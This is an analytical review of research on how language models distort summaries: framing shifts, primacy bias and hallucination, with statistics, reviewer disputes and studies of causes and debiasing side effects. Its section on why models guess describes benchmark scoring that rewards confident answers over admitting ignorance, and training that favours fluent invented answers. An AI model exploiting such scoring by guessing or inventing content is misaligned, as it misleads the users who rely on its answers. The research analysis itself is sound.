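One reviewer complained that the paper did not justify its threshold of 0.05 or test other values. A gap of 0.05 is nearly half the range of the average similarities in the July version's full table, which all lie between about 0.82 and 0.93. With the bell curves estimated above, a threshold of 0.02 would give the baseline a score of 46% and the shuffle 39%. The shuffle appears to reduce primacy bias at thresholds below about 0.03 and to increase it at higher ones.

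The reviewer also asked whether the preference for the beginning was real, given how much the ranges of similarity overlapped. The group's t-tests show that the gap was real, because the average difference was significant for every model they tested. But the tests can't show whether it arises because the models favour whatever comes first or because writers put their main points first.

Another reviewer objected that the score omits the final third. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had reported similarity to the end separately, and that others could adapt the score to measure recency bias. Llama-3-8B's baseline summaries of reviews had a similarity of 0.836 to the last third, almost the same as to the middle. On average, then, they under-represented the ending about as much as the middle, but the score counts only the middle. A summary that drew equally on the first two thirds of the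 tablet review and ignored the last paragraph would pass, even though it would leave out that the customer is returning the tablet.

### How large a difference has to be

Weighted Token Decoding reduced framing changes for Llama-3-8B on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%. With n texts in each run and rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With these rates and 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the improvement of 0.9 points is little more than half of that. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors, or roughly three points here, before they treat it as more than chance.

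The formula assumes two independent samples, but both runs used the same reviews. A paired test would use only the reviews where the outcome changed. Suppose the method fixed 50 framing changes and introduced 41 new ones. The net gain would be nine, with a standard error of about √91, or 9.5, so the result would still be unconvincing. If the method had fixed 15 and introduced six, the same net gain would just reach the usual threshold for significance. The July version does not give these counts, but a method that alters word choice throughout a summary probably changes more than 21 labels in 1,000.

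Under the unpaired test, 12 of the 90 framing results are clear improvements, 33 are clear deteriorations, and 45 are within the margin of error. All 12 improvements are for Phi-3 on reviews, where the baseline was unusually bad, and 15 of the deteriorations are for Llama-3.2-3B on reviews. If no method had any effect, about four or five of the 90 results would still fall outside that margin by chance.

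Nearly all of the increases in the primacy results are too large for sampling error to explain. But if the baseline and mitigated runs differ in something besides the method, a larger sample would not correct for that difference.

### Errors in the framing labels

GPT-4o-mini can also introduce errors into the framing score by mislabeling the source, the summary or both. Alessa and colleagues report 92% agreement with star ratings, but on a slightly different task, in which the model guessed the number of stars instead of choosing a framing label. They report no such check for interviews or summaries.

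Suppose the model that labels sentiment is right 92% of the time, and that its errors on a review and on that review's summary are independent. Even if every summary preserved the review's sentiment, both labels would be right only about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). The labels would differ in most of the remaining cases, so a perfect summariser would have a framing-change score of about 15%. The two Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo scored between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews.

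Their summaries may still have been imperfect. The errors are probably not independent, since the model is likely to give a faithful summary of an ambiguous review the same wrong label as the review itself. Some of the 8% also comes from customers whose stars do not match their words, which would affect both labels equally. The true floor is therefore probably well below 15%. But it is unlikely to be zero, and a method for writing summaries can't remove errors made by the model that labels them. Such a floor would fit the results on reviews, where no method got below 13.6% for any model and only Phi-3, which started at 34.5%, improved much.

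### What the 60% hallucination rate counts

The main hallucination rate, 60.33%, is the average share of true recent news that the three models rejected (25%, 65% and 91%). It does not measure how often they invented content.

The models answered with only one word, so they could not have invented anything. Phi-3 alone also has a large influence on the average, which would be 45% without it.

Press coverage missed this distinction. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* refers to an "alarming 60% hallucination rate" in a headline about summaries, although the study did not measure hallucination in summaries. UC San Diego says more accurately that the rate applies to questions about news, but it describes the items as "either real or fake", while the arithmetic gives 60% only for the real ones.

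The difference matters for a joint mitigation because a change that makes a model more willing to answer "True" would reduce this rate but could leave the number of unsupported statements in its summaries unchanged.

### The dispute with the reviewers

The paper's three reviewers gave it overall scores of 2, 3 and 4 on a scale where 4 means acceptance to the main conference. The most critical reviewer argued that a summariser has to choose what to emphasise, so a change of emphasis or a slight change of tone could be good editing.

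Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts to which editorial judgement should mostly not apply. They said that a summary of a customer review should keep the customer's opinion, and that in an interview "all parts are equally valid". The area chair, who oversees the paper's reviewers, disputed the claim about interviews, writing "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization", but agreed that a change of sentiment is arguably always bad in a review summary.

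The area chair has the better argument, because an interview may open with greetings or return to the same point several times, and a summary that gave each third of the interview equal space would be worse. The group could have tested its assumption by asking people to mark the important statements in a sample of interviews. It could then have based the primacy score on how closely the summary matched where those statements appeared.

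The critical reviewer also asked for a comparison with human summarisers. The group accepted that it could not say whether people would do better, but replied that people could not summarise at the scale at which companies use language models. It thought the relevant question was whether the models' biases are acceptable for automated systems. That is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a model, but a human baseline would help to show how much a remedy could achieve. If careful human summaries changed the label of 12% of reviews, a method that changed 13% would have little room for improvement.

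The third dispute was over using one language model to judge others. The reviewer feared that GPT-4o-mini would miss errors it shared with the models under test. Alessa and colleagues answered that they had followed good practice by choosing a different and more powerful model as the judge, and the area chair did not share the reviewer's fundamental concern.

Later work gives some support to the reviewer. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini, to choose between a human-written and a machine-written summary of the same article. To limit preference for longer texts, they used human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models that wrote the others for 100 words. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same. The judging models rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all of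 them preferred the machine summary more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases.

This is more of a warning for anyone who adds the missing human baseline, because a language model might rate the human summaries lower for their style. It is not evidence that the framing labels are wrong, since choosing the better summary is a different task from labelling sentiment. Fang and colleagues also found that larger judges tended to prefer the summary shown last and smaller ones the summary shown first. A judge with either bias is a poor choice for testing a remedy for primacy bias, unless the researchers vary the order.

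### Two studies that disagree about order

Researchers can test for primacy bias more cleanly with summaries of several documents than by comparing how well a summary covers each third of one text, because they can put each document in each position. When every document appears first, second and third equally often, differences in content cancel out.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* used this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a moderate preference for the first article. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in similarity for neutral articles and those that supported abortion rights, and about 4% for those that opposed abortion rights. The second and third positions did not differ. The effect was significant only on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and not on the overlap of word sequences or on a measure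 of whether the source supports the summary.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had 13 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, summarise groups of news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Each model received the articles in four orders, one random and three designed to test the effect of the opening position. Neither the quality nor the political fairness of the summaries changed significantly with the order, and the researchers concluded that position bias "no longer presents severe issues".

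One of their models, Gemma-3-27B, had a primacy score of 23.7% on reviews in the work of Alessa and colleagues. The difference between one long review and several short articles may be part of the explanation, but the measures also differ. The abortion study measured how close each summary was to the article in each position, whereas Huang and colleagues mostly measured properties of the whole summary, some of which would stay the same even if the model always favoured the first article.

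Their measure of equal fairness is the difference between the largest and smallest share of sentences with a given political leaning. Suppose a model writes six sentences, of which three lean left, two are centrist and one leans right. The shares are 50%, 33% and 17%, so the gap is 33 points. If the right-wing article comes first and the model then writes three right-leaning sentences, two centrist and one left-leaning, the gap is still 33 points, even though the order has changed which view dominates.

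The null result is therefore weaker evidence against primacy bias than it seems. The positive result is also limited to one model, one topic and 40 sets of articles. Together, the results suggest that article order can influence which articles a summary resembles, without necessarily changing its factual support or overall quality.

Huang and colleagues also provide better evidence than the eighteen-method comparison that a remedy can have a side effect. They published their baseline prompt, a plain request for a comprehensive summary, and compared it with four prompts designed to reduce political bias. In all three model families, the summaries written with those four prompts named fewer of the people, places and organisations in the sources. The prompts improved or worsened the overall political balance, depending on the model, but barely changed how closely the sentiment towards individual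 people and organisations matched the sources. The researchers suggest that asking for fairness narrows what a summary includes. The summaries could also have named fewer people, places and organisations because they were shorter, so a follow-up should hold length constant.

### What buyers did

The measures so far describe texts. To test whether a change of framing affects people, Alessa and colleagues showed 70 participants reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, either in the original or in a model-written summary. In every summary, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

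Participants who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The summaries also raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%. Alessa and colleagues describe the first result as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two conditions were equally large, the published chi-squared value of 78 implies about 660 decisions, or nine or ten per person. The test treats all decisions as independent, although one person's choices are likely to resemble each other. But even with only 70 independent decisions, one per participant, the gap would be about three standard errors.

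It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the framing, because the summaries also differed from the reviews in length and style. A short, tidy text might make a product sound better whatever its tone. A third group reading summaries with unchanged sentiment would separate the two effects, but neither the researchers' replies to reviewers nor UC San Diego mentions such a group.

The researchers also chose examples with extreme framing changes, so the result doesn't apply to framing changes in general. In the July figures for reviews, only about 4% of summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. If all of these had the full 32-point effect, they would lead to about 1.3 extra decisions to buy per 100 summaries. The true number is probably lower, because most such changes would be milder than those in the experiment. The most common change, from positive to neutral, might make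 people less likely to buy, but the experiment didn't test it.

The framing score gives the same weight to every change of label. A remedy could therefore improve the score by preventing many mild changes while letting through a few more reversals, which might leave buyers worse off. A reviewer had asked how much distortion it takes to affect a decision, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that their experiment did not show this.

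The stakes were low, since participants only stated what they would do. Abeer Alessa, the paper's first author, told Live Science that framing changes could also affect how people see a case when models summarise health documents or the profiles of students applying to schools. That's plausible, but a doctor or an admissions officer may read more carefully than a person choosing a headlamp, and the experiment can't show whether framing changes would affect them as much. It also didn't measure the effects of primacy bias or hallucination, so there is no common scale for comparing the harm each distortion causes.

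### A comparison with human summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) provides the kind of human baseline that the reviewers missed, though for a different fault. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the source. For example, a paper might report that a drug helped the patients in one trial, while the summary states that the drug helps patients.

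DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. People overgeneralised too, but less often, so much of the problem is avoidable.

Overgeneralisation overlaps with hallucination and framing changes. The broader claim is a faithfulness hallucination because the source does not support it, and it changes the framing by making a finding sound more certain or more favourable. A sentiment label would often miss this change, because a cautious positive result and an overconfident one are both positive.

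The study also found that models asked to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. This is stronger evidence of a prompt backfiring than the Self-Awareness Prompt's primacy scores, because the researchers compared the conclusions directly, without using an embedding or a threshold. They did not establish the cause, but a request for accuracy may lead models to write in a more authoritative style, with fewer of the qualifications that limit a scientific claim.

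### Faults in assistants that people use

Laboratory tests with short prompts and small models do not show how often such faults reach the public. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For this study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

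The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with serious problems in 31%, such as missing or misleading attributions. Another 20% had major problems of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information. (The categories overlap, so an answer could count in both.)

These figures are closer than the 60.33% to what a user would encounter, because the assistants wrote full answers and could search the web. They are also harder to attribute to a cause, because an outdated answer might come from the model's training, a poor search or a bad summary of a good article. Each would need a different remedy. The percentages describe the assistants in mid-2025, and the assistants have changed since then.

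The journalists also checked whether the answers gave enough context and separated opinion from fact, which is close to framing in the broad sense. They did not vary the order of the sources, so the study can't reveal primacy bias. Its main advantage is that people judged several faults in the same answer. A trial of a joint mitigation would need to do the same, since an answer can have a neutral tone and still attribute a quotation to the wrong person.

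## Research on what causes each distortion

A single remedy is more likely to reduce all three distortions if they share a cause. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces the cognitive biases of language models to three sources: the training texts, the order in which a model processes its input, and later training on human raters' preferences. The second source applies mostly to primacy bias, and the other two apply to framing. Factuality hallucination has a separate explanation, which concerns how developers train and score models.

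### Primacy bias and the order of reading

In each layer of a language model, attention updates every token's internal representation with information from other tokens. The causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. In the tablet review, the representation of "I am returning the tablet" can therefore include information from the opening praise, but not the reverse.

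Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed mathematically how this asymmetry grows from layer to layer. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each token. But half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so after two layers the third token draws 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

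With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 100% whatever the text is about. For a token at a later position j, the share after t layers is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between zero and one. The limit shrinks faster the later the token comes.

Real models are less extreme than the networks in the proof, which consist only of attention and lack the connections that carry each token's own representation forward from layer to layer. The first tokens in a real prompt also usually belong to the instruction, not the source. Some of the attention they receive may have little to do with their content, since *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) cites studies in which early positions received very high attention even when they were irrelevant. The causal mask therefore explains a general bias towards the start of the prompt better than it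 explains why a summary would draw more on the first third of a review than on the second.

Position encodings, which give a model information about where tokens are, partly offset this pull by favouring nearby tokens. In one simple type, with decay strength m, the most influential token lies about

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. If m is 0.1, that is 19 tokens back in a network of two layers and about 300 in a network of 32. A deeper model therefore reaches further towards the beginning. The rotary encoding in Meta's Llama models weakens distant tokens much more gently.

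Wu and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks on sequences of eight labelled items, followed by a query that matched at least one of them. In the test sequences, the same item appeared in two positions, with the correct label on only one. The networks answered correctly more often when the correct label was on the earlier copy, even though the training data had no positional pattern. Adding layers strengthened this bias, while position encodings weakened it.

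### The habit of putting the main point first

Training data can also teach a model to favour certain positions. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues arranged the training sequences so that the answer always matched either the first item or the last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. This dip did not appear when the training data had no positional pattern. Networks with a causal mask but no position encodings learned to favour only the beginning.

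News stories usually put the main facts first, so a model trained on many of them, some with summaries, could learn to repeat openings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* cites work from 2019 in which models favoured early content when summarising news. The experiment with labelled items shows that this kind of learning is possible, but its data were random vectors, so it can't show how much news writing contributes to primacy bias. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately emphasise early positions for summarisation. That would suit many news stories, but not a review that ends with the customer returning the product.

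The two causes may need different remedies. Reordering the input can spread the effect of the causal mask over different parts of the source, but it can't remove a learned preference for sentences that sound like openings, because a model could recognise them anywhere. This could help explain why some preference for the first third seemed to remain when Alessa and colleagues shuffled the sentences.

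The causal mask also does not make every model favour the beginning. The video study found no single pattern across nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. When summarising two short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first video better, while Gemini-3.1-Pro covered the second better. If the imbalance was the same in every pair, GPT-5.4 covered about 35% more of the reference content for the first video than for the second, and Gemini covered about 44% more for the second than for the first. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, and the results may not carry over to text. Still, a correction that always boosts later content could help one model and harm another.

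### Framing, pretraining and later tuning

Developers pretrain a model on a large body of text and then finetune it, for example on instructions paired with good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage does more to shape a model's cognitive biases. They measured 32 biases, including the framing effect, by comparing a model's choices on a neutral prompt with its choices on a prompt designed to trigger the bias. A score of 1 means the model fully follows the expected bias, 0 means no systematic bias, and −1 means the opposite tendency.

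Tuning can change these scores greatly. The table shows three of them for Google's T5 and for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes over probable ones. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the researchers scored it separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | T5 before tuning | T5 after tuning | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after tuning |
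|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

These models differ in both their pretraining and their tuning data, so the scores alone can't separate the two causes. The researchers therefore finetuned each model on the other's instruction data as well as its own. They repeated every combination with three random seeds to see how much of the variation was due to chance. They then checked which models had similar sets of scores.

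Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern, and the random seed made only a small difference. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases originate in pretraining and that tuning changes how they appear. Tuning also matters, since T5 had almost no belief bias on valid arguments until developers tuned it.

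The experiment is indirect evidence about framing changes in summaries. It tested whether a model chooses differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate", and a model could resist that wording but still make a customer's complaint sound milder. The closest evidence on tone comes from Krasitskii and colleagues, who reduced the flattening of emotion by changing a penalty during preference training. Later training can therefore alter a model's tone, even if the tendency to flatten emotion began in pretraining.

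Human raters may contribute too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which raters preferred responses that agreed with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model that learns from such ratings might omit "from time to time" when describing the tablet's connection issues, because the sentence reads better without it. A rater who sees only the summary could not notice the omission. Neither finding concerns the sentiment of summaries, so the idea that raters' preferences cause the common shift from positive to neutral remains a guess.

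### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The group argues that pretraining produces such errors and that the usual way of scoring models preserves them.

The argument about pretraining compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

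error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model writes something false. On the right, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are. The group argues that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements should then write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

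Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the data indicates how many are missing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% wrong, even if its training data contain no errors.

Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average 2p − 1 points and beat abstaining only when p was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, since adding a few tests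 for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

The fact-checking test of Alessa and colleagues has the same weakness, because it allows only "True" or "False". A method that taught models to recognise what they don't know could not get credit for it. The formula is also of no use for this test. Each true item has one false counterpart, so |V|/|E| is 1, and the lower limit falls to zero or below. (Kalai and colleagues treat true/false questions in separate theorems.)

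Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The two claims are compatible if refusing to answer counts as a failure to match the truth. Reducing hallucination could therefore make summaries less complete, because a model can avoid errors by leaving things out.

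The effect of human raters on hallucination is less clear. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that raters' preference for confident answers teaches models to invent plausible ones. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both could be true, since raters may recognise a common misconception but not notice an invented birthday.

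The argument about missing birthdays does not explain why a summariser misstates facts it has been given. Kalai and colleagues do include errors that contradict the prompt, such as DeepSeek-V3 counting two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". But admitting ignorance would make little sense as a remedy when a summary attributes the tablet's battery problem to the Kindle.

### Position in the source and faithfulness

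A better explanation for some faithfulness hallucinations may be that models process parts of a long source poorly, which would connect these hallucinations to primacy bias. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether summaries are less accurate about material in the middle of the source. The study used six collections of news and scientific texts, most with 100 examples of five documents or sections each. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama models and two Mixtral models.

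Wan and colleagues used MiniCheck, a model that checks whether a text supports a claim, to compare every sentence of a summary with every document. They kept only each sentence's highest score, so a sentence supported by one document was not penalized for lacking support in the others. Comparing the whole summary with each document would have confused accuracy with coverage. If a summary had five sentences, each faithful to a different one of five documents, it would have seemed only 20% faithful to each.

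In four of the six collections, most models were more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in the middle. The Mixtral models leaned more towards the beginning, and Gemini-1.5-Pro did best in the middle on one collection of very long inputs.

The middle sections of a scientific article may be harder to summarise, so this pattern alone doesn't show that position is the cause. The group therefore had GPT-4o summarise inputs reordered to put the most important documents at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The table shows the faithfulness scores.

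| Texts | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical articles (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Groups of scientific papers (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Very long inputs (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Putting the important documents in the middle gave the worst results in only two of the five collections, and the one-point gap for news could easily be chance. The abstract's claim that this placement makes models less faithful is therefore too general. The result for MultiXScience is more convincing, because its documents were already in random order and both tests showed a weakness in the middle. Putting the important documents first was never the best of the three options. With very long inputs, putting them last was better by 22 points.

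The evidence supports a link between position and faithfulness, but not a simple one between primacy bias and faithfulness. A summary can cover the opening of its source more heavily and still describe the end as accurately as the beginning.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* seems to disagree, since it found that order had no significant effect on factual support. But it compared the whole summary with each article separately, which again confuses factual support with coverage. Its results suggest a different overlap, between primacy and framing. The author argues that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and argumentative structure. The similarity scores are consistent with this, but nobody rated the tone of the summaries, and the first position's average advantage was only 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore.

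### Attempts to correct for position

Wan and colleagues also tried several ways of making GPT-4o treat all positions equally. Simple instructions to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents sometimes made the summary more faithful to those documents, but the model often failed to follow the instruction to focus on the middle. On the medical articles, its summaries were most faithful to the middle when it was told to focus on the top.

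The more elaborate methods all produced less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt, on every collection. One method summarised each document separately and merged the summaries. Another summarised the first document and updated that summary with each new one. The updates tended to preserve either the original summary or the latest document, which replaced neglect of the middle with a bias towards the end. A third method combined summaries written from different document orders.

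The Partial Summaries Ensemble in the eighteen-method comparison works much like the first of these methods, so it could also make summaries less faithful. A likely reason is that each extra round of summarising gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and later rounds don't include the original text. The comparison covered only one model from 2024, and the group did not tune its prompts carefully.

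### Stereotypes that override the source

Models can also misread a short source if it conflicts with what they learned in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested this with stereotypes about age, gender, disability, religion and social class. They wrote short scenes, each with a multiple-choice question about who did what. In one scene, two neighbours receive bad news, and one has to calm the other before a coffee table gets broken. One neighbour has post-traumatic stress disorder and the other has wavy hair.

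Each scene has three versions that differ only in such characteristics. In the first, the person who fits the stereotype does the act. In the second, the other person does it, so in this example the neighbour with PTSD is the calm one. In the third, both people have the same characteristic. Every version states the answer, so a wrong choice is a faithfulness hallucination.

To compare two versions, the group counted the scenes that a model got wrong in only one of them. If b scenes went wrong only in the first version and c only in the second, the test statistic is

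X = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With 30 errors in one direction and 10 in the other, X is 10, above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance. The researchers ran the test for each combination of seven models, five kinds of stereotype and three pairs of versions, and 85 of the 105 results were significant.

All seven models made the most mistakes in scenes that contradicted a stereotype and the fewest in scenes that confirmed one. The difference was significant in 32 of 35 comparisons. Scenes that contradicted a stereotype also led to more mistakes than scenes without one in 34 of 35 comparisons. Confirming a stereotype usually helped, but less reliably. The researchers counted 19 significant results, but two of the published values are significant in the opposite direction.

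Stereotypes affected how often the models confused the two people whose characteristics differed, but had no significant effect on how often they chose a bystander. The models were nearly as confident when they confused the two people as when they answered correctly, so a remedy that flags only uncertain statements would miss many of these mistakes.

This is good evidence for a cause because the versions of a scene differ so little. But choosing one of four people is much simpler than writing a summary, and a stereotype is neither a framing change nor primacy bias. The finding matters for a joint mitigation mainly because the direction of the effect depends on the source. Weakening a model's stereotypes should prevent errors about a calm neighbour with PTSD but could add errors where the stereotype pointed to the right answer. A test set with only one kind of scene would give a misleading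 result.

### Nine biases in conversation

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, looked for connections between biases more directly by testing whether a user who shows one bias makes a model show the same bias or a different one. They tested nine biases, including framing, anchoring (relying too heavily on a starting value) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). They paired each bias in the user's message with each bias in the model's decision, which gave 81 combinations, and used 300 messages for each.

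Eight models made each decision with no earlier message, after a neutral message and after a biased one. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of having any message, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the bias in it. Llama-3.1-8B was more biased after either kind of message than with none, but the neutral message increased its bias more. Its average strength of bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one.

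Overall, a biased message increased bias in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051. It made no difference for GPT-4o and reduced bias by 0.064 for Claude-3.5-Haiku. A neutral message increased bias in every model except Claude-3.5-Haiku.

The models did not tend to copy the user's particular bias. For Llama-3.1-8B, a biased message changed the strength of the matching bias by −0.020 and of the other biases by −0.026, which is not a significant difference. The other seven models showed the same pattern. A message's effect depended more on which bias the researchers were measuring in the model. Almost any message strengthened the planning fallacy, while biased messages tended to weaken the bandwagon effect (following the majority).

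The map doesn't include primacy bias or hallucination, and its framing score concerns decisions, not summaries. Its models were also old by August 2026. Its main lesson for mitigation is that tests of prompts that warn against bias need a suitable control, because these prompts also lengthen the input, and Weerasekara and colleagues show that added text alone can change behaviour. This might help explain why five very different prompt-based methods gave such similar primacy scores in the eighteen-method comparison. To find out, researchers would have to compare each warning with a neutral instruction of the same length.

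### Shared causes and their consequences for a remedy

Primacy bias and factuality hallucination have the most clearly different causes. Making better use of the middle of a document can't give a model knowledge of events after its training, and rewarding "I don't know" doesn't train it to use the middle better. A method that addresses only one of these causes should therefore leave the other distortion about the same, unless it has a side effect.

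Primacy bias and faithfulness hallucination overlap more, because both can occur when a model uses part of the source poorly. A method that helped a model use the whole source in a single pass could reduce both. Splitting the source is riskier, because summaries of separate parts may cover the middle better but misstate how the parts relate.

Raters' preference for confident wording may contribute to both framing changes and hallucination, which overlap when a summary overgeneralises. Developers could test this by training one model on ratings from people who see the source and the summary, and another on ratings from people who see only the summary. If the explanation is right, the first model should make fewer unsupported claims and preserve the original tone more often. There is no reason to expect it to show less primacy bias unless its raters also check which parts of the source the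 summary leaves out.

Stronger incentives to avoid unsupported claims could instead make framing worse, if a cautious model leaves out complaints that it is unsure about.

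## Side effects of changing a model to fix one fault

A method that reduces one fault may affect another, even if the two have different causes, because both depend on the same network. Researchers can test this by altering a model to reduce one fault and then measuring others. The four studies below did this for social stereotypes, safety, image descriptions and decision-making, but not for framing changes or primacy bias in summaries.

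### Reducing one stereotype at a time

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of 160 experiments, they targeted stereotypes in one category (gender, profession, race or religion) and then measured stereotypes in all four.

They used StereoSet, a benchmark in which each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English. The anti-stereotyped one is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so the ideal is 50. The coherence score, LMS, is the percentage for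 which at least one of the related continuations beats the unrelated one. A third score combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If a technique lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers coherence to 78, the model is less stereotyped, but its combined score falls to 70.2.

The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. In untargeted categories, the score fell significantly in 31.5% of the measurements. The group doesn't report how many untargeted scores rose significantly, so these percentages don't show that harm was more common than benefit. But if the techniques had no effect, tests at the usual 5% level would find a significant fall in only about 2.5% of cases.

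It's less clear that one bias was turning into another. The combined score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points when the techniques targeted profession and 3.20 points when they targeted race. Such similar losses suggest general damage to how the models handled these items. Chand and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the training texts link religion, ethnicity, gender roles and occupations so closely that a model can't represent them separately, though both explanations could be true.

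Religion had the largest side effects in both directions. However, the test has only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race, so one changed item moves the religion score by 1.3 points.

The techniques also often failed at their main task. Each row of the table covers 40 runs.

| Technique | What it changes | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Weights in one layer | 72.5% |
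| Prompt Debiasing | The instruction before the text | 45.0% |
| Activation Patching | Activations in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Logit Steering | Activations in one layer | 35.0% |

Overall, the score fell in 78 of 160 runs, or 49%, about what random changes would produce. BiasEdit did better, but the group trained it on StereoSet examples and apparently tested it on StereoSet too. Its results also varied the most. In one run, it greatly reduced stereotyping in an untargeted category, but coherence fell by more than 20%.

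Coherence fell on average in seven of the ten models, and generally by more in the smaller ones. Chand and colleagues suggest that small models store concepts more compactly, so a change to one disturbs more of the others. The models also came from different developers, so size may not be the only reason. Alessa and colleagues tested their eighteen mitigation methods on models of similar size, so if this pattern holds, the side effects in their comparison could be larger than in current models.

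### How activation steering works

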